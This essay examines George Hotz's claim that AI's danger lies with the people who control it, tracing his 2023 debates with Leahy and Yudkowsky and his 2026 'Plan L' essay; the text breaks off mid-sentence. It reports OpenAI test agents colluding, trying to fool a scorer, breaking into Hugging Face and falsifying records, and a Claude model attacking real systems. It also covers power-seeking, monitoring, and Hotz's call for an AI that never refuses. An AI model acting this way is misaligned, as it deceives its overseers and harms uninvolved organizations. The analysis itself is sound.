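# George Hotz's claim that the danger of AI is the people who control it, not misaligned AI

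## What did Hotz claim in 2023?

George Hotz, an American programmer, argues that the main danger of artificial intelligence comes from the people who control it rather than from AI with aims of its own. He made the case most fully in a 2023 debate with the AI safety researcher Connor Leahy, where he said he feared a few people having superintelligence while he had none. His remedy was to spread AI as widely as possible. In November 2026 he wrote that he had come to take AI safety more seriously, though he still feared centralized power more.

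Hotz first became known for breaking into consumer electronics. At 17, he worked out how to unlock the original iPhone, according to a speaker biography from USENIX, an association for computing professionals. He later hacked Sony's PlayStation 3, and Sony sued him. He founded comma.ai, which makes driver-assistance systems for ordinary cars, and then tiny corp, which writes software for running neural networks and builds computers to run them at home. In *Episode 3* of the Open Source Initiative's podcast on AI, the host introduces Leahy as a founder of the research collective EleutherAI and the head of Conjecture, an AI safety startup. Hotz's other opponent that summer was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks AI will almost surely kill everyone. The *Full Transcript* of Yudkowsky's interview on the Bankless podcast describes him as a decision theorist and AI researcher who started the LessWrong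 blog.

Alignment usually means that an AI system reliably pursues what the people it serves intend. A misaligned system pursues aims that nobody who built or runs it intended. Hotz often uses "aligned" differently, to mean that someone or something is on his side, so he can say that Google is not aligned with him. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI that does what they ask. Hotz most fears one form of misuse, concentration of power, in which one person, company or government holds far more capable AI than everyone else. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a looser term for AI with roughly the range of a human mind.

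### Three conversations in one summer

In June 2023 Hotz discussed AI safety at length with the podcaster Lex Fridman (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for George Hotz*). He also gave a political reason for starting tiny corp. He said that if Nvidia's chips became ten times better than everyone else's, whoever could secure Nvidia would gain a great advantage, and he wondered how long it would be before the company came under government control. His "central thesis about the world" was that whatever centralizes power is bad and whatever decentralizes it is good.

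In early August, Hotz debated Leahy for ninety minutes on Tim Scarfe's podcast, Machine Learning Street Talk. Hotz spoke first, and his opening statement of five or six minutes is the closest he has come to stating his full thesis.

He then debated Yudkowsky live on Twitter and YouTube, with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderating. Glasp's *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023), a summary page for the video, gives the date as 15 August. They mostly discussed how quickly AI could improve and whether superintelligent AIs could make deals with one another that left humans out. Hotz granted that AI might do the research that makes the next AI more capable, and that this could repeat, which is known as recursive self-improvement. But he thought it an extraordinary claim that this process could accelerate out of control inside a server farm and kill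 everyone, and he expected no superintelligence within ten years. Yudkowsky replied that a wide enough gap between AIs and humans would be fatal however long it took to develop. They barely discussed who should own AI, except when Yudkowsky confirmed that he wanted international control of AI chips. Both men agreed that a central authority with that power sounded terrifying.

### The argument step by step

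The case Hotz put to Leahy runs roughly as follows.

1. Machine intelligence will pass human intelligence. A person from 1980 and a person from 2020 are much alike, Hotz said, while an Apple II and a 2020 MacBook are not. One line is nearly flat and the other climbs, so they cross, and he saw no reason for the climb to stop there. He expected a gradient with no sudden step.
2. Nobody can stop this short of catastrophe. Political decisions may slow it down or speed it up, but only something like a nuclear war, an engineered plague or a meteor would reverse it.
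3. People can still choose who holds the new power.
4. The more intelligent party rules. A chicken farm has many chickens and one "chicken man," and nobody doubts who is in charge. His size does not explain it, because "cow man" rules animals much larger than himself.
5. People are already unaligned with each other. Everyone is trying to scam everyone else, in Hotz's telling, and people team up mainly to do it better or to defend themselves. An AI with some strange new belief would join a species that already holds every belief under the sun.
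6. The danger is therefore that a few people or institutions, unaligned with everyone else, acquire "godlike powers." If only trusted people may have powerful AI, Hotz is a chicken. The remedy is to give it to everybody.

Hotz, Yudkowsky and Leahy agree on much of this. Hotz called the point about intelligence basic LessWrong material and said he agreed with Yudkowsky on everything up to attacking data centers. Leahy said he agreed with most of Hotz's opening statement.

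Leahy disagreed about who would be the farmer. Hotz imagined a human owner with a superintelligence at his command. Leahy expected the AIs themselves to take that place, since nobody knew how to make them serve anyone, and he asked why a farmer would go on keeping chickens once he had a better source of food. He added that horses did not fare well after people stopped needing them for transport. This reply is strong because the rule that intelligence beats size, if it holds, also applies between an owner and a machine cleverer than the owner. To answer it, Hotz must also assume that an AI you own is on your side and that many rival AIs keep one another in check.

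On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Hotz called the idea of a machine rebelling against its creator "sci-fi B movie garbage" and said that if an AI wrote viruses, it would be because a human had told it to. In his August debate with Leahy, he conceded that certain kinds of AI would seek power, but he trusted other AIs to thwart them. "I'm worried about alignment as a political challenge," he told Leahy, as opposed to a technical one. The existential risk that troubled him was that "government gets control of AGI" and nobody can compete with it, rather than that an AGI goes rogue.

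Hotz thought AI was dangerous. According to his USENIX biography, written when he was starting out in the AI business, he believed that "we have about 19 years left on this planet." When Fridman asked whether he agreed with Yudkowsky that AI would almost surely kill everyone, he answered, "Yes, but maybe for a different reason." He said nuclear weapons have not killed everyone because they are hard to use for any military purpose. A country that wins a war wants to dominate the losers, and irradiated rubble is no use to it. He described AI as a smaller button that people will actually press. He also expected AI to generate entertainment so absorbing that people might forget to eat or stop having children.

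A few minutes later he narrowed the claim, saying that AI would destroy what we now call society but that killing the whole species is "incredibly hard to do." Speaking with Leahy, he accepted that humanity will eventually find a doomsday device and that AI will make this happen sooner. He disagrees with Yudkowsky more about where the danger comes from than about how dangerous superintelligence is.

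### Open source, no pause and a cap on shares

Hotz advocated open-source AI, by which he usually meant open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. He admired Meta for releasing its LLaMA language model. He told Fridman that he had lost $80,000 investing in Meta the year before and that the release had made the loss worthwhile.

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, however, Hotz said that a company could reasonably keep its weights closed because they were its product, though it would be polite to publish model designs and fundamental breakthroughs. He was angry that OpenAI cited safety as a reason not to disclose the number of parameters in GPT-4. Accepting closed weights is hard to reconcile with giving intelligence to everybody. A published design is of little use to someone who cannot afford to train the model, and if the best weights stay private, a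 few companies control the intelligence that Hotz wanted everyone to have.

Leahy asked Hotz what the two of them should do if they found a powerful new algorithm in their basements. Hotz said they should post it on GitHub, the code-sharing site, because otherwise federal agents would come to the door and take it. He was assuming a tenfold improvement, which he thought too small to upset the balance of power, and he did not believe in millionfold ones. Leahy answered that a thousand copies of a system as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann could improve their own efficiency, and the advantage would soon grow beyond tenfold.

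Leahy wanted a pause of a few years to learn more about how intelligence scales. Hotz objected that this treats the present as free of risk, when thousands of nuclear weapons are already aimed and ready. He compared it to blaming comma.ai for one accident with its device when the car would have had five without it. He also thought that "anything that looks like pausing" would turn out worse than releasing the technology to everyone, because he feared who would control it in the meantime.

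He did accept one kind of regulation. On Bankless, Leahy had proposed temporarily capping the number of calculations in a training run, the long computation that produces a model. Hotz agreed that training could become dangerous at some scale, but he put that scale far beyond GPT-4, at the point where someone could repeat all of humanity's thinking in 24 hours. Instead of a fixed cap, he wanted to limit the share of the world's computing power that any organization could own. He said no organization should own 51 percent, that the limit should perhaps be 20 percent, and that no single training run should use a large part of the total.

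The figure of 51 percent comes from cryptocurrency. Bitcoin and similar systems record payments in a chain of blocks. Computers compete to add the next block, and users accept the chain that took the most computation to build. Anyone with more than half of the network's computing power can privately build a rival chain, overtake the public one and undo payments that others thought were final. An attacker who starts *z* blocks behind is certain to catch up eventually with at least half of the power. With a smaller share *q*, the chance of ever catching up is (*q* / (1 − *q*))^*z*, which is about one in 4,000 for an attacker who has 20 percent of the power and starts six blocks behind.

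AI has no such tipping point, because a developer with 30 percent of the world's chips and much better software may be ahead of one with 60 percent. Leahy immediately objected that a cap on shares works only if everyone has similar software, and said the large laboratories know many tricks that open projects do not. Hotz suggested forcing the laboratories to publish. Leahy also objected that more than a hundred actors already had enough computing power to "break the world" if they found the right program.

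The two caps address different fears. Leahy's would limit how capable any AI could become, while Hotz's would limit only how far one owner could get ahead of the others. Under Hotz's cap, every owner's AI could still grow as the world's supply of chips grew. Hotz did not say who would enforce his cap against a government, the owner he feared most.

### Abuse by the few and misuse by the many

"The danger is people" can mean that the few who hold powerful AI will abuse everyone else, or that if many people have AI, some will do terrible things with it. Hotz feared the first and was willing to accept the second. When Leahy asked whether open release would give lethal technology to people who want humanity dead, he replied, "Well, sure." He pointed out that terrorists use the encrypted messaging app Signal, which he still thought was a great good.

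He had several reasons for ranking the dangers this way. He told Leahy that individual federal agents were no worse than serial killers, but that the government had killed far more people than all serial killers combined. When Fridman supposed on the Lex Fridman Podcast that a lone expert with AI could outdo the intelligence agencies at manipulating the public, Hotz disagreed, drawing on his own experience as a hacker. He said he could find the flaws in a web browser but could not patiently exploit them for five years, as agencies could. This is a good observation about human hackers, but it is weaker once the hacker has a machine that never tires or gets bored, which is how Leahy described future systems.

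Hotz also told Fridman that good people outnumber bad ones, so if everyone gets AI, more of it goes to good people, whereas a small group might turn out to be either. He thought a small group was more likely to be bad, because "it's always the bad humans who get power." When Fridman worried that a chatbot would help someone build a bomb, Hotz answered that a person who couldn't find the instructions without a chatbot couldn't get the materials either. But a majority of good people is reassuring only if they can block or repair the harm the minority does, and even a very large majority may be unable to do that if one person has a sufficiently destructive weapon.

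Hotz told Fridman that he would respect, and even defend, the position that nobody should have AI, just as he could respect someone who thought nobody should have guns. He could not respect the position that only "trusted authorities" should have AI.

Hotz's predictions rest on a preference about how to live. He told Fridman, "I'll always take anarchy over tyranny," because under anarchy "you have a chance." Leahy challenged this by asking why he did not live in Somalia. Hotz conceded that the typical American is less afraid than the typical Somali and compared himself to a tiger that stays in the zoo for the easy food. He added that America was a better place to build the AI that would let him escape, ideally on a spaceship.

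Leahy then asked whether Hotz would still want to distribute power widely if anyone could use pliers and duct tape to build a device that destroyed the universe, with no possible defense. Hotz replied that in such a world we are dead whatever we do, and that the only coordination that could prevent it would take so much tyranny that "I'd rather die." Leahy thought that large numbers of people could agree to a ban without being tyrannized, each giving up only the freedom to build the device. Hotz doubted that such a pact could hold beyond a group small enough for everyone to know everyone else.

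## Is an AI aligned with you if you own it?

Giving everyone an AI protects people only if each AI works for the person who has it. In the debate with Leahy, Hotz said he did not consider alignment a hard problem, because if you own the computer, run the software and develop the software, "the AI is aligned with you."

The last of those conditions is much harder to meet than the other two. Anyone with enough money can buy a computer and run a downloaded model on it, but very few people can develop a model. Someone running LLaMA at home in 2023 owned the computer, but Meta had chosen the training data and trained the model. For Hotz's remedy to help ordinary people, an AI has to be aligned with its owner even when someone else developed it.

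### Loyal but easy to fool

In response, Leahy asked Hotz to suppose he had a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters, a computer to run it on, and all the money and time he needed. Could he make an equally good model that nobody could jailbreak, meaning trick into doing what its developers had trained it not to do? Hotz said no. Leahy asked why not, if the model was aligned.

Hotz replied that Leahy was describing "unexploitability," which he strictly distinguished from alignment. When he wants a person to do something, he asks whether they want to do it and whether they can. An AI that plays chess for him and loses may have been trying its best. He was confident that an AI would be willing to do what he wanted, but worried about whether it would be able to. He said he could build an aligned system but not an unexploitable one, "especially not by a more powerful intelligence."

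The distinction is real, since a bodyguard who falls for a con artist's story has not changed sides. But Hotz wanted his AI to protect him. In his opening statement he said that his real worry was AI manipulating people, and that his best defense would be an AI in his room telling him "I got you." A loyal AI that outsiders can turn against him is a poor defense, particularly if the outsiders are governments and large companies with stronger AIs. When Leahy asked what would stop him from building AIs to target Hotz's, Hotz admitted that his would not be immune and that a weaker intelligence can never stand up to a stronger one. He was counting on competition among many AIs to make up for that weakness.

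Leahy also pointed out that it can be hard to tell whether a system failed because it lacked the skill or because it was not aligned. A chess program that loses on purpose can leave the same record of moves as one that plays badly. So even if willingness and ability are separate, the owner may not know which one the system lacks. The distinction also gives no reason to think that owning an AI makes it willing, which Hotz needed to show.

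### The chess queen

Leahy had a reason to doubt the willingness too. He expected powerful optimizers (systems that search hard for the actions that best achieve a goal) to seek power by default, acquiring resources and options because these help with almost any goal.

Hotz at first disagreed. He said humans want power mainly because their ancestors spent billions of years in a fight to the death, and AI will not have that history. If an AI did seek power, he said, it would more likely be because a human gave it that goal.

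Leahy accepted this account of human ambition but said his argument didn't depend on it. He asked Hotz to imagine looking inside a chess-playing program with very advanced tools. He would expect to find a circuit that favors trading a pawn for a queen, all else being equal, because a queen can do what a pawn can do and more. Nobody gave the program the goal of having many queens, but queens help it win whatever its plan is. Leahy said that staying alive and having energy, resources and intelligence would similarly help an AI achieve most goals it might have.

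The idea can be put in one line of mathematics. Let *A* be the set of outcomes a system can bring about now, and *B* the set it could bring about with some extra resource. If the resource takes nothing away, *B* contains everything in *A*. Then for any goal *u*, which scores outcomes by how good they are,

max *u* over *B* ≥ max *u* over *A*.

An extra resource never makes the best achievable outcome worse and often makes it better, even if *u* does not mention the resource. But this inequality assumes that the resource is free. Real resources take effort to acquire, and acquiring them may provoke resistance. Giving up a resource can also serve a goal, as when a good chess player sacrifices a queen for checkmate. So the argument supports a tendency to gather resources, and the strength of that tendency depends on the effort and risk involved and on how far ahead the system plans.

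Hotz conceded the point to Leahy, saying "I shouldn't have challenged that," and called power-seeking inevitable in an optimizer. He did not think it would emerge from GPT, but he thought the right sort of algorithm would produce it and that people would build that algorithm. The rival AIs he was counting on may protect the world from a single power-seeking AI, but they give that AI's owner little reason to trust it.

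Leahy then asked why a power-seeking AI that Hotz regarded as a buddy wouldn't manipulate him. Hotz agreed that he couldn't stop it if it decided to betray him. He planned to treat it as a friend. He said it would want to hurt him only if he held it back, so he promised to let his future AIs be free and to lobby for their rights. Leahy objected that keeping a human alive, fed and housed would itself hold the AI back. Hotz said he could fend for himself, and that on the day he couldn't, he would be ready to die. Leahy respected his consistency but expected that an AI wouldn't care how nicely anyone treated it unless someone solved the hard technical problem of making it care. Hotz doubted that it could be solved. He would be nice to the AI and "hope for the best," which he thought was all anyone could do.

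Hotz was also relying on human psychology here, which he had ruled out a few minutes earlier. He warned that an AI kept in a box would hate, resent and kill its keepers. But if AI lacks human ambition because it did not evolve as humans did, it may lack resentment and gratitude for the same reason, and kindness might have no effect on it. An AI could learn something like gratitude from human writing, but Hotz would need evidence that it does, and that the gratitude lasts when the AI would gain from betrayal.

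### What does "aligned" mean?

In his ninety-minute debate with Yudkowsky, Hotz said that alignment was not a hard problem, that he did not believe it existed, and that he had never understood the word. These claims are more consistent than they seem, because they refer to different kinds of alignment. He thought it was easy to make a machine loyal while its owner could still control it, but he did not believe people could control a machine smarter than they are. He agreed with Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would always get out of any box, and he proposed befriending it and hoping for a good outcome. So the most confident version of his first premise covers only AI weaker than its owners, although the debate was about superintelligence.

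Hotz's complaint about the word "alignment" has merit. Leahy offered a definition he attributed to Yudkowsky: alignment is whatever, once solved, makes turning on a superintelligence a good idea. Hotz said this was like defining democracy as the good thing. He was right that the definition describes a desired result but not what anyone would have to build to get it. He also asked which values an AI should be aligned to, and whether it should do what a human says or what the human means. People disagree about what is good, and they often say one thing and mean another, so a developer has to answer both questions.

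Leahy offered to drop the word "alignment", and his argument does not depend on it. The chess example requires only a system that pursues a goal and finds resources useful. People can also recognize clear failures without a complete theory of success, as when an AI does something that neither its user nor its developer wanted. Hotz's own phrase, "on my side," raises the same question he put to Leahy, because it does not specify whether the AI does what he says or what he means.

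### "Plan L, for local"

Three years later Hotz, who blogs as geohot, gave a partial answer in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (July 11, 2026). He attacked the AI 2040 scenario, whose proposed Consortium he regarded as a world government. He nicknamed that approach "Plan A, for autocracy" and proposed "Plan L, for local," in which your AI runs on your own hardware and "never refuses a request."

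In his everyday examples, he wants an assistant that finds the cheapest hotel without partnering with a booking site, removes the ads from a Kindle, and prints a résumé without installing the printer maker's app. In other, deliberately outrageous examples, he wants the AI to disable the drunk-driving detector in his car and, if he has killed his wife, to help him avoid getting caught. He asked ChatGPT the murder question, got little help, and declared that it had failed "a real AI alignment test."

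ChatGPT had failed a test of loyalty to its user, but if OpenAI trained it to refuse such requests, it was doing what its developer intended. Hotz's complaint is about whom an AI should serve. Local ownership helps with that, because a company cannot withdraw a downloaded model or quietly change it to favor a business partner.

A break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, shows why an owner may need this kind of independence. In July 2026 its staff had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' guardrails blocked the work because the guardrails could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines,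 which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to another company. They advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack, but said this was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

However, refusing an owner's request is a different failure from pursuing aims the owner never intended. A model with unintended aims may accept every request and then do something else, or do what the user asked by means the user would have forbidden. Running the model locally removes the company's control over later use, but the model keeps whatever dispositions training produced. Hotz compared his ideal AI to a gun, which does not argue when its owner pulls the trigger. Unlike a gun, an AI agent can work unsupervised for several days and choose its own targets.

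Hotz did offer a reason why a local AI would stay loyal. "If you can't kick it, it's not aligned with you," he wrote, and he imagined telling the AI that if he went to prison, the police would auction it for scrap. The threat works only on an AI that wants to avoid being scrapped, and such an AI would have the same reason to resist an owner who planned to switch it off or replace it. Plan L is also hard to reconcile with his promise to Leahy to treat AIs as free equals, since a free equal can refuse to help cover up a murder.

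On his geohot blog, Hotz now put less weight on intelligence itself. "You cannot take over the world with tokens," he wrote, referring to the pieces of text a language model produces. A chip takes three months to make even though humans are barely involved, and parts arrive late or broken however clever the planner is. This is a fair objection to stories in which a disloyal AI conquers the world overnight. It also weakens his own 2023 argument, in which the farmer rules the chickens because he is more intelligent. If intelligence brings limited power over the physical world, a government that monopolizes it is less frightening too.

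### Behavior the trainer did not choose

Under Hotz's condition that the owner develop the software, an owner could try to train out unintended aims, but results on emergent misalignment suggest that training can also introduce them. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples to give it a particular skill or style. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on one narrow task makes a model misaligned on many questions that have little to do with that task.

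Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe emergent misalignment as broad but uneven: a model may give misaligned answers to some evaluation questions and not to others. They varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run to see whether a developer could teach the model the task just as well while keeping it better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples of this among the schedules they tried.

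They also looked at activations, the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Fine-tuning shifted the activations for the training prompts and the evaluation prompts in moderately to highly similar ways. This suggests that the effects of narrow training spread because it changes something the model also uses elsewhere. Activations from before the fine-tuning could also be used to predict detailed alignment scores afterwards. This gives Hotz some support, because someone who has the weights can inspect activations, while a customer who only sends questions to a company's server usually can't. But the owner has to know how to inspect them, and the scores measure answers to questions, which are weaker evidence about what an AI will do when it acts in the world.

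### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

On the day Hotz published Plan L, OpenAI's AI agents were breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI met all of his conditions, since it had developed the models, was running them, and controlled the computers they ran on.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. Each task required an agent to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, and many of those 198 were impossible as set. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another and began looking for ways to cheat. They reached the open internet, broke into Hugging Face, and later gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

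Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt reconstructed much of this during six days at OpenAI (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most were copies of an internal research model, and about 5 percent were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released.

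Nobody had asked the agents to attack another company, and their instructions told them to use only the intended flaw. They wanted information about the automated scorer because they thought it would check how they had obtained their answers, and they hoped to fool it. The scorer made no such check, so the effort did not improve their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" and says that agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed."

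The agents pursued their assigned test too hard and by forbidden means, but they had not refused their owner anything. That is close to the "ruthless personal assistant" Hotz wanted. Their written reasoning shows that the main problem was not a lack of understanding, either. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and added, "Yet goal solution." Another hesitated over the harm it might do, then continued when a fellow agent posted "GO," which it treated as authorization. Hotz's distinction between disloyalty and exploitability does not hold here, because one AI gave in to pressure from another and both acted against the company that owned them.

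The incident also has a parallel to Leahy's queen. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group, though no one had set access as a goal. It also found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, including probing the system around the task. The agents were GPT-style models that OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Hotz had expected power-seeking to come from a different kind of algorithm than GPT.

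The test's unusual conditions limit what anyone should infer from it about an AI at home. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards, and the impossible tasks encouraged cheating. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT, and found that these could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. It also said that its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have raised an alarm more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. These protections came from outside the model. A local owner could install similar ones, but someone who follows Plan L and just downloads a model that never refuses won't have them.

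Owners also have to notice that something is wrong. An OpenAI team saw agents leaving messages in late May, but the company's leaders didn't grasp the importance of this. The alert that led OpenAI to the July activity came only on July 19, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined contained records the agents had falsified. These were small, obvious experiments, and the agents said they aimed to deceive the scorer rather than humans. Still, a person at home with one computer would have trouble catching a more careful deception.

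The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in these accounts shows them trying to seize power over people. Some withdrew when they saw what the others were doing, and one called it "clearly unethical." Hugging Face found that the intruders had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but it found no tampering with its public models. Wijk and colleagues did not study whether the agents would have done something much worse in other circumstances, so that question remains open. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) emphasized that the agents had coordinated to acquire resources and internet access. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) offered a "middle ground" between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. Even on a mild reading, the agents did things their owner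 had forbidden.

Another AI company, Anthropic, had the same problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Of the 43 runs, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers nine in which the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. Four other incidents are weaker evidence of misalignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Claude may have attacked real systems because it thought they were practice targets. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious, so such behavior appears to be rare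 in that data.

Most of the time, then, current models probably do roughly what their developers want. evhub (2025) published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, before these incidents. The essay called most language models at the time "pretty well aligned", but evhub remained very worried about future ones. In October 2026, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's claim that misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they judged its report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Their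 review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. If they are right, much of the present safety comes from the models' limited capabilities, and an owner will lose that protection as the models approach the superintelligence Hotz wants everyone to have.

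## Would many competing AIs keep people safe?

Hotz was counting on other AIs to contain any AI that sought power or was tricked by an outsider. When Leahy told him that someone a hundred times smarter than him would get the power Hotz sought, Hotz replied that this would happen only if nobody else was that smart. If everyone were, he said, they would thwart him just as people do now.

Competition among many AIs would keep people safe only if the AIs were roughly equal in strength, a defender could hold off an equally capable attacker, and the AIs did not join forces against people.

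### How far ahead can one AI get?

Hotz expected tenfold advantages rather than millionfold ones for two reasons. He told Leahy that hardware and software have improved at similar speeds, citing algorithms for factoring large numbers, and running a company had taught him that even a real discovery takes years to put into production. He therefore rejected the idea of a hard takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence within days or weeks. He titled an August 10, 2023 post "There is no hard takeoff," and wrote on his geohot blog in July 2026 that there was "still no hard takeoff."

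In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), Hotz estimated that the world's machines had 2 zettaflops of computing power (a zettaflop is 10^21 calculations per second) and that all human brains together had 160,000. Machines would need about 16 doublings to catch up. The world was adding 0.5 zettaflops a year, so he assumed a doubling every four years, and at that rate machines would need more than 60 years to catch up. But 0.5 zettaflops was 25 percent of the total, and if growth compounds at 25 percent a year, the total doubles about every three years and machines catch up in about 50 years.

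But this compares all machines with all people, while Hotz's argument depends on how one owner compares with another. A home computer capable of one petaflop (10^15 calculations per second) would have had one two-millionth of his figure for the world total. A company with a tenth of the total would have had 200,000 times as much computing power as that home. Even if both had downloaded the same model, the company could have run far more copies of it.

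Leahy's reply about copies can be written as a multiplication. Take a system with a tenfold advantage, run a thousand copies, and let them make themselves ten times more efficient:

10 × 1,000 × 10 = 100,000.

The middle factor, the number of copies, depends on hardware. A rival with as many computers can run a thousand copies of its own system, which brings the advantage back to a hundredfold. The last factor is a bigger problem for Hotz's argument, because the leader's copies can do research that widens the lead, and the improved copies can then do more. Hotz proposed publishing the algorithm as a remedy, but parity would then depend on the discoverer giving the advantage away.

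Leahy did not expect a hard takeoff either, though he couldn't rule one out. He pointed out that a human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet humans went to the Moon. If AI behaves similarly, a modest difference in computing power could produce a very large difference in what the AI can do. Yudkowsky cared about the size of the gap, not how fast it opened. When Hotz said more time would let people solve alignment, Yudkowsky laughed and said he had seen the people working on it.

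Speed affects whether everyone else can keep up. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Dean Ball of OpenAI, who found it about as good at agentic coding as the best public models of the first quarter of that year, a lag of roughly four to six months. Dellinger also cites benchmark results that put Kimi K3 level with Anthropic's Claude Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Both comparisons leave out unreleased models, such as the internal one that took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

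A lag of a few months favors Hotz's argument when AI progress is slow, but less so when it is fast. If some measure of capability doubles every *d* months, a developer who is *L* months behind faces an opponent 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable. With a five-month lag, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and 32 times as capable if it doubles every month. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, reported in *AI #193* (2026) that Anthropic had warned investors it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." If that happens, open models could stay five months behind and still become much weaker relative to the best closed ones.

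The followers may also stop releasing their models at some point. According to Ball, Chinese laboratories release their weights because they are behind and few people would pay for their models. If he is right, a laboratory that caught up would have less reason to release its weights. Ball works for a company that loses business to free models, and Dellinger suspects this is his real objection. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors, and called them "already a duopoly" by revenue.

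The technologist Ramez Naam disputes that frontier AI naturally tends toward monopoly. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), he defends much the same position as Hotz, that concentrated power is the greatest risk and wide access is the protection against it. But Hotz told Leahy that only about "2 and a half" of the world's 190-odd countries are truly sovereign: the United States, China and perhaps Russia. If centuries of competition among equally intelligent humans left so few independent powers, Hotz needs a reason to expect competition among AIs to leave more.

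### Can a defender keep up?

Giving AIs equal strength would do little to protect people if attacking were much easier than defending. In his opening statement to Leahy, Hotz said it was clear that encryption favored the defender, at least for now, and that nuclear bombs favored the attacker. He said "it's unclear" which side AI favors. He hoped for a world in which a crowd could still overpower one person but no single attacker could.

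His best example was Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. He argued that an AI a hundred times smarter than people, released into today's world, would break into all of Azure and take over its chips. But if Azure had an equally powerful AI formally verifying its security, which means proving mathematically that the software meets its specification, the attacker would get nothing.

Formal verification can rule out whole classes of bugs, but it covers only what the specification includes, and the physical chips may not behave as the proof assumes. Hotz also gave a reason to doubt that companies would use it everywhere. In his geohot post about two weeks later, he argued that even superhuman programmers will write bugs, because anyone who writes none is coding too slowly and "in a competitive enviroment you will lose." The competition he relies on to restrain AIs therefore also pushes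 their owners to run buggy software.

A defender also depends on other people's software. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #192* (2026) that red teamers, who attack systems to test them, had reached Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in third-party products. Anthropic was exposed in this way even though it had some of the strongest AI in the world.

Anthropic had tried a different way of helping defenders in April 2026, when it restricted its Mythos model to them through its Project Glasswing program. Hotz would have given the model to everybody at once. A restricted release gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool. But it helps only the defenders the company selects, and small hospitals and water utilities also have software to repair. Naam objects to such arrangements, arguing that defending critical infrastructure requires broad access.

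The head start is short in any case. Mowshowitz reported that by early November, GLM 5.3, a newer version of the model that Hugging Face had run on its own machines, could compromise the Firefox browser. A week earlier, he had written that red teamers and other well-meaning hackers were behind most of that autumn's important break-ins, so the break-ins had done no major damage, but that everyone was living on "borrowed time." Then thieves took billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026) describes another rise in incidents later in November, some of which companies blamed on AI overloading their systems or on crashes caused by hurried repairs. The rise in break-ins suggests that defenders with good tools still need time to use them, and the immediate open release that Hotz favors gives them none. However, the rise can't show what would have happened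 under such a release, or without Project Glasswing.

Encryption, Hotz's example of a technology that favors the defender, may need time too. In *AI #197* (2026), Mowshowitz reported that US agencies and large technology companies were urging a rapid switch to new encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers. He thought some new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if closed American models did not have a large lead. The parity Hotz wants would protect people from whoever is ahead, but it would also remove the lead that protects many of them from everyone who is behind.

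Leahy's hypothetical homemade doomsday device is the extreme case of attack having an advantage over defense. He thought Hotz was wrong to dismiss a world where such a device is possible as already lost, because nobody knows in advance whether we live in one, and a policy should do reasonably well either way.

Suppose the device is possible with probability *p*, and that open release then leads to certain disaster while restriction prevents it with probability *s*. If the device is impossible, let open release turn out well with probability *a* and restriction with probability *b*. Open release is then the better bet only if

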